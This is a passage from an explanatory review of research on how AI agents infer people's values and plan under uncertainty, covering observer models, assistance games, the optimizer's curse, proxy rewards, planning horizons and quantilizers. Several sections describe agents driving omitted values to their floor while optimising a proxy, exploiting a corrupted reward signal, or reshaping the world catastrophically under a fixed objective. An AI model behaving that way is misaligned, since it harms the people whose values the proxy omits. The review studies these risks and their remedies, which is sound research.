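The realistic Boltzmann observer did no better than chance on two of the tasks, mainly because its calculations never converged. The Boltzmann observer that knew the path in advance beat the new observer on every task at this late stage, so the table supports the budget-limited model more as a way to save computation than as a better account of behaviour. A pilot gave better evidence for the account. Eight people guessed the goals behind ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the new observer's and at 0.51 with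 those of the Boltzmann observer that knew the path. When someone turned back for a forgotten key, the Boltzmann observer treated it as a random reversal and kept its earlier guess.

In their main comparison, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the inefficient paths with the same budget-limited model that the observer assumed. People might plan differently, so the team also tested the observer on paths from five people. The observer ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the spelling task.

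*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), by members of the same group, adds two more kinds of mistake. In its model, people can confuse a goal with a similar one, for example by spelling "paer" when they want "pear", and they can carry out an action they did not intend. In one of the paper's gem puzzles, the player needs two more keys to reach the red gem but spends the first too early and gets stuck. The 18 people in the analysis recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the player opened the first door, though they knew the player could no longer reach it. The new observer model also inferred the red gem at that point. The Boltzmann observer model's estimate shifted toward the yellow gem, because that was the only one the player could still get without a key.

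Across 16 such paths, the new observer's guesses correlated with people's at 0.87. On paths where the only mistakes were unintended actions, it did slightly worse than observers that allowed only for that kind of mistake. Adding kinds of mistake to a model gives it more ways to explain each action, which can make it less accurate when the person makes only the simplest kind.

### Simplified pictures of the task

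People also plan with simplified pictures of the world. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2023) imagine someone who wants to buy coffee at a bakery in a closed courtyard but ends up at a fast-food chain. The only way into the courtyard is through a building, and this person has not noticed that it is unlocked. An observer that assumes everyone sees the open door concludes that this person prefers fast food.

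Their remedy is to infer the reward function R together with T̃, the person's picture of how actions lead to results. They also give a bound on the cost of ignoring T̃. It limits how much performance on the real task can differ between an agent that learns with the person's picture and one that assumes the person plans with the true process T:

gap ≤ γR_max/(1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ is the discount factor, R_max is the largest reward in absolute size, and the last term is the total difference between the true and imagined probabilities of what happens next, for the action where that difference is greatest. The bound rises quickly as the future matters more, and it is informative only when the difference is small. For someone who thinks an open door is locked, the last term is 2, its largest possible value. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is then 180, but no two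 policies can differ in value by more than 20.

Rane and colleagues tested the idea on mazes with two goals, one pink and one yellow, and blocks with passages that some walkers don't recognise. In the hardest case, a walker who prefers pink reaches it in only one of three mazes, because the other two require a passage the walker doesn't recognise. An observer that inferred only rewards was confident that the walker preferred yellow. An observer that inferred rewards and limits together correctly chose pink, as did 70% of 100 human participants. Over all four cases, people's judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint observer's and at 0.757 with the reward-only observer's. These correlations rest on only four data points, so the hardest case is more informative.

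The joint observer had to consider only two pictures of the maze, one with passages and one without. Every observer described so far likewise starts with a short list of ways people go wrong. It needs some such list because behaviour alone provably cannot separate values from mistakes. If the real mistake is missing from the list, the observer has a misspecified model and will explain the behaviour with the wrong values.

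### Helping while still unsure

An agent that plans for people must act as well as observe, often before it knows what they want. An *assistance game* models this situation. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the assistant's actions, and θ is the human's goal or values. Only the human knows θ. Both try to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, so the assistant gains nothing by winning approval for work that does not serve θ.

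The two-player game reduces to a planning problem for one player if the assistant has a fixed model of how the human acts for each possible θ. The human is then part of the assistant's environment, and θ is a part of the state that the assistant cannot see. This makes the problem a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which an agent chooses actions step by step while part of the state is hidden. The assistant uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ after each human action, as in inverse planning. It also takes into account that some of its own actions will lead to better evidence about θ than others.

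In the strip-of-land example, suppose the agent considers access weights of 0.4 and 0.7 equally likely. If it must act at once, its best option is the park, with an expected value of 2.8. If it waits for one resident to choose, and knows that β = 1, the expected value rises to 3.86, close to the 4.0 it could get by knowing the weight. With β = 0.2, waiting raises the expected value only to 2.93. If a month's delay lowered the value to residents by half a point, the agent should wait when β = 1 but not when β = 0.2, so it needs an estimate of β to decide whether to wait.

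People can also choose actions that tell the robot more about what they want. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation in which a human wants soup and a kitchen robot thinks the goal is salad. The human does nothing for one turn. A standard observer learns little from this, because it assumes that the human acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. But a human who wanted salad and knew the robot was uncertain would have added spinach, so waiting suggests that the goal is soup. Fisac and colleagues call a human who chooses actions partly to inform the robot *pedagogic*, and a robot that interprets them this way *pragmatic*.

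They compared the two approaches on a version with four recipes. A simulated human followed the Boltzmann rule, and the robot began with no information about which recipe was right.

| Human's β | Success, standard observer | Success, pragmatic robot with pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Unlimited | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when the teacher is very unreliable. Even in the other rows, the human in the right-hand column behaves exactly as the robot expects, so the table shows the benefit of a convention that both sides already know. Fisac and colleagues point out that more than one convention may be possible. If a human can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, using the red button for the blue object and the blue button for the red one works as well as matching the colors, provided the human and the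 robot both use the same convention.

### An assistant for more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Solving a POMDP exactly is infeasible for most realistic problems, and early assistance games had only about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players place and break blocks. An assistant tries to help without seeing the design of the house. Each action that brings the structure closer to the design earns a point, and each wrong block loses one.

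Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard method that adjusts a policy by trial and error. PPO could easily build a known house, but it failed when the design was hidden. The assistant contributed 0% of the house, and the simulated human needed 203 block actions, versus 200 when working alone. They think the reward was too noisy to learn from, because it depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess was often wrong. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing blocks lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Their best modified version of PPO built 7% of the house.

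The AssistanceZero method separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the hidden house design and the human's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to simulate the results of each move. The assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158, while the completed share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the advantage came from what the network had learned.

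All of this depends on the simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight versions and compared them with recordings of five people. The two that only maximised reward, one of them an approximation to Boltzmann rationality, were by far the worst at predicting what people did. The Boltzmann-like version finished 96% of a house in five minutes, whereas people finished 42%. Versions that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but finished just 13% to 18%. The best version overall combined imitation with planning and finished 44%. This supports the claim that an assistant needs a realistic model of human limits. But the best version copied people's habits without explaining how their mistakes arise, so it may not carry over to tasks without recordings.

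Real people also needed significantly fewer actions when an assistant trained with that model helped them than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The participants could see the finished design as a transparent blueprint. People with unsettled or conflicting values would be harder to help, and the game's definition excludes them because it assumes that the human knows θ.

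Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with a language model playing the human. The simulated human would have to make human mistakes. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that language models that reason before answering maximise expected gains by default, and *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found consistent, outcome-driven choices that did not replicate human thinking. Both studies tested the models' own choices, not their estimates of other people's values, so they are only indirect evidence about the proposal. A simulated human that chooses too well could teach an assistant to overrate people's reliability, with the same overconfidence that β = 1 produced above. Instructions to the model might reduce the problem, since *Sparks of Rationality* also found that reasoning models were better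 than others at reproducing the direction in which emotions shift human choices.

### What theorems guarantee, and for which humans

Experiments cannot show how well an assistant will do in games that nobody has tried. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove guarantees for a game repeated over T rounds. In each round the human sees the current preference θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Their measure of failure is

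regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

where the human's policy assigns an action to each preference and the assistant's policy assigns a response to each human action. With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ such pairs, too many to check.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid the search by showing that the problem has diminishing returns, which allows efficient approximation. Their algorithms achieve α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, with regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4). In the long run, the pair earns at least about 63% of the best possible reward per round, and halving the remaining shortfall from that level takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two agents agree on a code beforehand, regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the shortfall takes only about four times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can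 guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

The guarantee relies on strong assumptions about the human. Before each round, the human must use all past preferences to compute the policies that a central planner would choose for both players, and then follow the human's policy. These policies change rarely, which gives the assistant time to learn the right responses by trial and error. The theorem also requires that all the human's preferences are fixed before the game starts, so the assistant cannot influence them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that without this condition, optimal assistance is not learnable in general.

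Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that some games need no long learning period. In their example, a human and a robot each add one block to finish one of two shapes. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A human who wants A puts a block at the side. A human who wants B could start with either, and a standard observer assumes that this human chooses at random, so it treats a side block as only twice as likely under A as under B. A robot that reasons this way and starts with a 20% probability on A raises it to 33% after seeing a side block. It still considers B more likely, so it puts its own block on top and spoils shape A. It would have taken a top block as proof of B, so a human who wants A has no way to get it. Assuming a more rational human does not help, because the side block is a perfectly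 rational choice for both goals.

The pragmatic robot further reasons that a human who wants B and expects to be watched by a standard observer will put the first block on top, because that removes all doubt. A side block must then mean A, so the robot can be certain after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution in any game where each goal has its own signal and signalling does not lower the human's reward. The proof applies in the limit where both players are perfectly rational and the human anticipates how the robot will interpret each move.

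Real people may not think about the robot. A human who wants B and ignores the robot will start at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot then becomes certain that the human wants A and adds a second side block, so the pair score 0 points. The standard robot would have put its block on top, and they would have scored 2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so gives them more control over the result. Someone who learns the pragmatic robot's convention can get either shape, while the standard robot in this example will never build A, whatever the human does.

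## The view that an agent unsure of people's values should plan and optimise less

However well an assistant infers what people want, it usually then chooses the plan with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. Some researchers think this last step causes much of the harm. An agent that searches for the highest-rated plan tends to find plans it has rated too highly, and searching harder can make this worse. On this view, an agent unsure of people's values should plan less far ahead, consider fewer plans, or choose at random among several good ones. How much this helps depends on whether the agent's errors come from random noise, a value missing from its model, or the search itself.

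### Why the best-looking option disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The paper defines an option's true value as what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computation would find. For example, a $50,000 consulting study might estimate a value that would cost millions to calculate exactly. Although each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

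In their basic example, three options each have a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker overrates the chosen option by that much on average. With ten options the figure is 1.54, and the same calculation gives 2.51 for a hundred. A satisficer that takes the first option it rates above 0 overrates it by 0.80 on average, however many options there are.

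Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that choosing the option with the highest of several unbiased estimates does not underrate that option on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

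The effect weakens when the options differ more. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates the choice by 0.54. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper understated the overrating, at 0.22 and 0.05, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

Errors that shift all the estimates in the same direction also weaken the curse, since they don't affect which option ranks first, while errors in opposite directions strengthen it. A planner that is unsure how people weigh access against quiet makes errors in opposite directions, because overestimating the weight on access raises its rating of the road and lowers its rating of the park. If it relies on a single survey answer, with the same noise as before, it rates its chosen plan at 4.45 on average, while the residents get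 2.30. With ten answers, the gap between the two falls to 0.11.

Overrating the chosen plan doesn't by itself make the choice among plans worse. It does harm when the agent compares its rating with something it knows more exactly, such as the cost of the project or the value of waiting for more evidence. An agent that expects a value of 4.45 would pay 3 for a plan that is worth 2.30 on average.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values that the agent holds before the analysis. The agent then takes the option with the highest *posterior mean*, which is the average true value given all the estimates. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, then

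posterior mean = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate toward m. It removes the curse completely if the prior and the assumed noise are right. The posterior means already account for every estimate, and the agent's choice depends only on those estimates, so the agent has no reason to revise an option's value after learning that it ranked highest.

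When all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, shrinkage lowers the agent's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. When some are noisier than others, shrinkage can change the choice, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains. Suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. An estimate of 5 for a tram line, with a noise of 3, shrinks to 2.2, while an estimate of 4 for a cycle path, with a noise of 1, shrinks only to 3.4, so the agent should prefer the cycle path.

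The main difficulty is finding the prior. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions should come from, and *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood. A prior that is too wide corrects too little. If three options are all worth 0 but the agent assumes that true values vary with a standard deviation of 2, it still overrates its choice by 0.68 after the correction.

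One reply is to estimate the prior from the estimates themselves, as in hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) attributes this method to Smith and Winkler. If a hundred estimates vary no more than they would from noise alone, the agent can infer that the options are about equally good and shrink the estimates almost completely. This works less well for a council with three options, because the agent can learn little from three estimates about how much true values vary.

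### Values left out of the reward function

Shrinkage corrects for errors that average zero, but an agent whose reward function omits something people value makes a different kind of error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising such a reward function leaves people worse off than before. In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the agent cannot raise every attribute indefinitely. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent receives a proxy reward function that depends on fewer than L of the attributes, and keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

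If this process converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

Reaching the floor isn't always a disaster, and they also prove when it is. For every level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a *compact* set, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays at u or above. This condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that, for any proxy of this kind, any omitted attribute and any u, there is a floor low enough that fully optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or lower.

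Suppose a town can choose any levels of access a and quiet q for which e^a + e^q is at most 200, and its residents value a + q. The agent's reward function includes only access, so the agent moves down the table.

| Access | Quiet | Residents' value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.293 | 5.29 |
| 4.605 | 4.605 | 9.21 |
| 5.293 | 0 | 5.29 |
| 5.298 | −10 | −4.70 |

The residents gain at first, because access starts out scarce and the agent can add a lot of it by giving up a little quiet. After the second row they lose. In the last step the agent gives up ten points of quiet for 0.005 of access, and it would continue if quiet could fall further. If the constraint were a + q ≤ 10, each added point of access would always require giving up one point of quiet. The residents would value an access of 1,000 and a quiet of −990 as much as 5 of each, so the condition would fail and harm would no longer be guaranteed.

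Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only the first two in the reward function. Overall utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers include.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to let the reward function refer to the whole state, so that it can penalise changes to attributes the designers did not mean to alter. An agent that had to keep the town's quiet at its starting level could raise access only by using spare resources, so the residents could not end up worse off. The other is to let people change the proxy at regular intervals. Someone who looked at the town in the second row of the table would add quiet to the agent's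 goals or tell it to stop. They prove that, at least in theory, this interaction benefits people even if the agent behaves as badly as the proxy allows. Both remedies require somebody to observe the attributes the original reward function left out, which is harder for community well-being than for advertising revenue.

Limiting the agent's ability to optimise is another way to stop near the second row. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed reward functions that score only outcomes, and compares two agents that know nothing of what people want. The first follows a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's values. Such a humanoid robot would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second knows the environment perfectly and maximises a reward function unrelated to people's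 values, so it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The paper sets a threshold between these two levels of performance and calls anything below it catastrophic.

They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed reward function of this type ends up below the threshold. To prevent this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large number of bits of information about people's values. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives results that are both safe and valuable.

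The capable agent in their model maximises its reward function exactly and never revises it, so the result does not cover an assistant that keeps learning what people want. The designer also still has to find the right limit. In the town example, the best stopping point depends on how much the residents value quiet, which the agent's reward function leaves out.

### Looking less far ahead

A shorter planning horizon is the most thoroughly studied way of planning less. Jiang and colleagues showed that it can improve decisions even when computation is free. An agent with a discount factor of γ looks about h = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Let H = 1/(1 − Γ) be the horizon that actually matters, where Γ is the discount factor for judging the results. In one of their theorems, the agent knows the true rewards and has n samples of what follows each action in each state. Its planning loss is then, with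 probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

R_max (H − h) + 2R_max h² √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n)

where R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities.

Lengthening the horizon reduces one term and increases the other. R_max (H − h) is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it disappears when h reaches H. The other term is the loss from trusting an estimated model, and it grows with the square of the horizon because small errors about what happens next compound over a long plan. |Π| also grows with the horizon. For an agent that looks only at the immediate reward, one policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities, provided there are no ties. With ten states, two actions and a long enough horizon, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal.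 An agent with little data can then choose a policy that suits only the chance features of its sample, which statisticians call *overfitting*.

A numerical example uses those ten states and two actions, rewards of at most 1, H = 100 and δ = 0.05, and counts all 1,024 policies. With about 10,900 samples per action in each state, the bound is lowest at a horizon of ten steps. Raising the best horizon to twenty steps takes four times as many samples. At ten steps, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 95, even though no loss in this problem can exceed 100. The formula explains why an intermediate horizon might be best, but it is far too loose for choosing one.

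The experiments are therefore better evidence that the effect matters in practice. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and Γ = 0.99. For each problem, they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 runs of ten random actions). They estimated a model from each data set, planned on it with various values of γ, and measured the loss in the real problem. At every data size, the best γ was on average roughly between 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to looking two or three steps ahead instead of a hundred. It rose with the amount of data, on average and in almost every individual problem.

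An agent can find a good horizon without knowing the real problem. In a further test, the agent repeatedly held back a third of its data, planned on the rest with each candidate γ, and checked the policies against the held-back third. The γ that did best in these checks gave a loss close to that of the best fixed γ at every data size.

All of this concerns sampling error, not a misspecified model. Even in a second version of the theorem, where the agent must also estimate the rewards, it has samples of the real ones. A council that surveys only motorists has no such samples of what residents want. If it followed the rule of planning further ahead as data accumulated, its horizon would grow with every batch of answers while its error about the residents stayed the same size. A shorter horizon also can't prevent a mistake made in a single step, such as building the road. Jiang and colleagues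 credit earlier work by Petrik and Scherrer with showing that a short horizon can also help when the model is only an approximation, so the idea may extend to misspecified models.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, show when an agent loses little by planning over a short horizon. Their bound on this loss depends on how strongly actions affect what happens next and how much the value of the best policy varies between states. If the agent's actions barely affect the future, as with a recommender system whose suggestions today do not affect tomorrow's, it loses little by ignoring the future, and an inaccurate model does less harm. The new bound is tighter than the older one when the model is accurate enough, which was true for most of the random problems they tried.

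They also consider agents that observe only part of the state, which include any agent that must guess at people's values. Such an agent has no more control over what it will observe next than a fully informed agent has over the real state. If its policy works nearly as well as the fully informed agent's, the values of the situations it can distinguish also tend to vary less. Both effects favour a shorter planning horizon. The second may not hold for an agent with a badly wrong picture of people's values, because its policy does much worse than the fully informed agent's.

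### When deeper search makes choices worse

An agent may have reasons besides limited data to look less far ahead. In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial games in which deeper search led to worse moves, which researchers call *lookahead pathology*. The searches used minimax, which estimates the value of positions several moves ahead and works back, assuming that each player will choose the best move available. In these games, each final position was a win or a loss independently of its neighbours.

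Chess programs, by contrast, had long improved by searching deeper. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises the explanation given by Nau and colleagues (2010), who found that pathology is most pronounced when players have many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and when the agent's estimates take only a few distinct values. Real games seldom combine all three conditions, though Nau and colleagues did find pathology in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah.

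As in chess, most plans that affect other people are probably about as good as plans that differ from them only slightly. Moving a park bench a metre, for example, hardly changes what residents think of the park. Irreversible steps such as felling an old wood are more dangerous, because two otherwise similar plans can differ greatly in value if only one includes such a step.

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether pathology also affects Monte Carlo tree search, the method that became known through programs for the game of Go. It explores one new position at a time. On the way down from the current position, it repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of

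average result so far + c √(log(visits to the position reached so far) / visits to the move)

The second term favours moves that the search has seldom tried, and c sets its weight. The search then evaluates the new position and includes the result in the average of every position it passed through.

To test the method, they generated games in which every position is truly won or lost. A *critical rate* sets the chance that a move other than the correct one turns a winning position into a losing one. No move is a mistake at a rate of 0, while every winning position has exactly one correct move at a rate of 1.

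They proved that at a critical rate of 1, more search leads to worse decisions if c is at least √(N³/(2 log N)), where N is the number of positions searched. This holds even if the agent evaluates every position perfectly. With c this large, the search spreads evenly over the whole tree, and the deeper it goes, the more the positions below a good move resemble those below a bad one. With two moves at each turn, all the positions one step below the winning move are wins, compared with half of those below the losing move. Three steps below, the figures are 75% and 62.5%, and five steps below, 69% and 66%. Most positions in a full tree lie at its deepest levels, so the averages for the two moves become almost equal.

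The condition is extreme, since c would have to be about 330 for a search of 100 positions whose results all lie between −1 and 1. Nguyen and Ramanujan found pathology at much lower values of c in their experiments. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and searched between 10 and 100,000 positions in each. At a critical rate of 1, extra search eventually lowered accuracy under every setting they tried. At 0.9 the effect was clearest with many moves per turn and a large c, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. The pathology occurred even though the estimates could take many distinct values, which does not fit one of the three factors from 2010.

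They also measured critical rates in real chess positions, using a strong chess program to judge who was winning. In 40% to 50% of the positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the result. But real chess also contains many positions where almost any move will do, and the researchers leave open whether Monte Carlo tree search becomes pathological outside artificial games. They recommend plotting decision quality against search effort before relying on more search. This is hard to do when people's values are uncertain, because measuring decision quality requires knowing what those people want.

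### Errors that do not reach the decision

An agent doesn't need to plan less if its errors don't affect its choices. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests this in a small simulated world where an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each situation. Six matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six do not, such as a colour and the position of a wandering object. The agent plans by predicting the results of each sequence of moves, and the researchers add errors of known size to chosen parts of the predictions.

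Two of the models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the model whose errors fell only on irrelevant features, and 37% with the model whose errors fell mostly on relevant ones. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with success. *Decision-relevant prediction error*, which counts only errors on features that affect the decision, had a rank correlation of −0.84.

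Small errors on relevant features did no harm either. The planner rounds predicted positions to the nearest square, so an error of less than half a square leads to the same move. Success stayed level until the errors exceeded half a square, then collapsed. Similarly, the planner with a wrong access weight lost nothing until the weight passed 0.59.

These results narrow the case for planning less. When Wang and colleagues made the agent search deeper, errors on irrelevant features remained harmless at every depth, but errors on relevant features did more damage. Small errors disappeared in rounding when the agent looked one step ahead, but over several steps they added up until the predicted position fell in the wrong square. A short horizon therefore helps only an agent whose errors affect something that people care about.

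To use this distinction, the agent has to know which features matter, and that depends on the task. In a second experiment, an added rule made the colour decide which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. A model that was unreliable about colour succeeded 82% of the time on this task, compared with 97% on the original, although its predictions were the same. An agent that is unsure of people's values has a similar problem, because it may not know whether they care about the colour.

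The planner in these experiments also had an exact table of the true value of every situation. Wang and colleagues tried and failed to estimate from data which features were relevant. Low error on their measure, decision-relevant error, did not always lead to good plans either. Among the models they trained from data, the one with the lowest decision-relevant error reached the goal just 4% of the time, because the designers had removed the irrelevant features and its predictions drifted away from its training data. Another model, trained on random actions, had few examples of the agent picking up the key and never learned what picking it up does. Its average errors were small, but it never reached the goal.

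### Choosing at random from the better plans

An agent that cannot tell which of its errors matter can still avoid relying entirely on its highest-rated plan. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that chooses at random from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, P, which might describe what a competent human planner would do. The agent ranks the actions in P by its own estimate of their utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that together have probability q, and draws one in proportion to its probability under P. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the cut-off as the lowest utility that a random draw from P exceeds with probability at most q.

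This limits the harm from anything that the agent's utility function leaves out. Keeping only a fraction q of the probability and scaling it back up to 1 multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P. If c(a) is a hidden cost of action a, and is never negative, then

expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under P

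The bound holds for every such cost, so the designer doesn't need to know what the utility function omits.

Suppose P gives equal probability to 1,000 plans that human planners might propose. The agent's ratings of them are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The ratings are correct, except that one plan would block a flood channel, a harm of 1,000 that its rating leaves out. In the worst case, the agent rates that plan highest.

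| Plans the agent draws from | Average rating | Expected hidden cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Best half | 8.0 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Best fifth | 14.0 | 5 | 9.0 |
| Best tenth | 17.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Best hundredth | 26.7 | 100 | −73.3 |
| Best one | 32.4 | 1,000 | −967.6 |

A moderate amount of selection gives the best result here, but only because the harmful plan is the top-rated one. If it were equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, the expected hidden cost would be 1 in every row, and the agent should take the top-rated plan. A quantilizer is therefore most useful when high ratings and hidden harm go together, as when the agent earns a high rating by sacrificing something that its reward function omits.

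Critics object that a quantilizer wastes value whenever the agent's ratings are right. By drawing from the best fifth of plans, it gives up 18.4 points compared with the best plan. The optimiser's curse may make that loss look larger than it is. If noise accounts for half the variance in the ratings, shrinkage halves the expected value of every plan, and the agent gives up only 9.2 points. A defender can also accept the remaining loss in exchange for protection against hidden harms. But the designer must choose q, and the best choice depends on how large those harms might be.

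A more serious objection is that a quantilizer depends on how good the plans in its trusted distribution are. If human planners would themselves choose a ruinous plan one time in ten, the bound at q = 0.1 allows the quantilizer to choose one every time. If they would almost never think of a very good plan, the quantilizer will almost never choose it. A plan they would propose once in a million times becomes likely only when q is near one in a million, and the bound then allows the hidden cost to grow by a factor of a million. Quantilizers are therefore more useful for improving somewhat on how people do familiar work than for finding solutions nobody has thought of.

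A related design needs no record of human behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that receives false rewards in some states, such as a robot whose reward signal is inflated whenever it is in the shower. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those where the observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. If 100 states pass the threshold and the reward is false in two of them, the agent has a 2% chance of picking one of those two, whereas an agent that maximised observed reward would probably choose one of them. The paper proves that the average loss is close to zero when false rewards affect only a small share of states. The guarantee fails if there are more ways to get a false high reward than a genuine one, which may be the case in a rich environment.

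Repeated use weakens the bound. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes three decisions in a row. In each, human planners choose its highest-rated option 10% of the time. Choosing that option in all three decisions causes a disaster that no single choice would cause. Human planners who decide independently each time would cause the disaster once in 1,000 runs. The quantilizer would cause it every time, because the best tenth of the distribution contains only that option at each step. Its risk is (1/q)³, or 1,000, times the human planners' risk, whereas the bound for a single decision is 1/q, or 10, times.

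The standard reply is that the agent should draw a single plan covering all three decisions. If it draws from the best tenth of complete plans, it causes the disaster at most once in 100 times. But it also gives up much of the possible gain, because human planners seldom choose the top-rated option more than once in three decisions. The agent would choose that option about 1.3 times on average, while an agent that treats each decision separately would choose it all three times.

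## The view that agents should act on norms and agreements

Supporters of a fourth view want planning agents to rely on *norms*, shared expectations about how to behave, when people's values differ and are hard to observe. To follow a norm that the parties accept, an agent needs to know the norm and recognise when it applies, whereas maximising what everyone wants requires the right weights for every group and a way to compare one group's gains with another's. For example, a council that always asked the neighbours before building would not need to know exactly how they weigh access against quiet, because it could propose the road, hear their objections and turn to the park.

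### Asking before building

Suppose the norm is to ask those affected and build only with their consent. Each round of asking takes a month and leaves the residents half a point worse off. The agent that puts the access weight at 0.7 proposes the road. The residents refuse, because to them the road is worth −0.8 and the empty land 0. The agent then proposes its second choice, the park, and they accept. After two months of delay the park is worth 2.4 to them, 3.2 more than they would have had from the road. The agent can reach this result without correcting its mistaken belief about their weights, because the residents judge each plan by their own values.

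Asking can also lose more points than it saves. An agent that averages ten survey answers has about a 2% chance of wrongly preferring the road, so building without asking loses the residents only 0.09 points on average, while asking loses them at least 0.5. With one survey answer, the chance of error is 26% and the average loss from building without asking is 1.10. Asking then loses 0.63 on average, counting the second month needed when the first proposal fails, so it is better to ask. The average losses from asking and from building without asking are equal when the chance of error is about 13.5%.

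The norm may not help even when the agent is wrong, because a yes-or-no question protects people from plans that are worse than nothing but not from plans that are second best. For example, the less noisy road described earlier would be worth 1.6 to the residents. If they compared it only with the empty land, they would accept it and end up with 1.1 after the delay, although they would have preferred the park.

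### What rational parties would agree to

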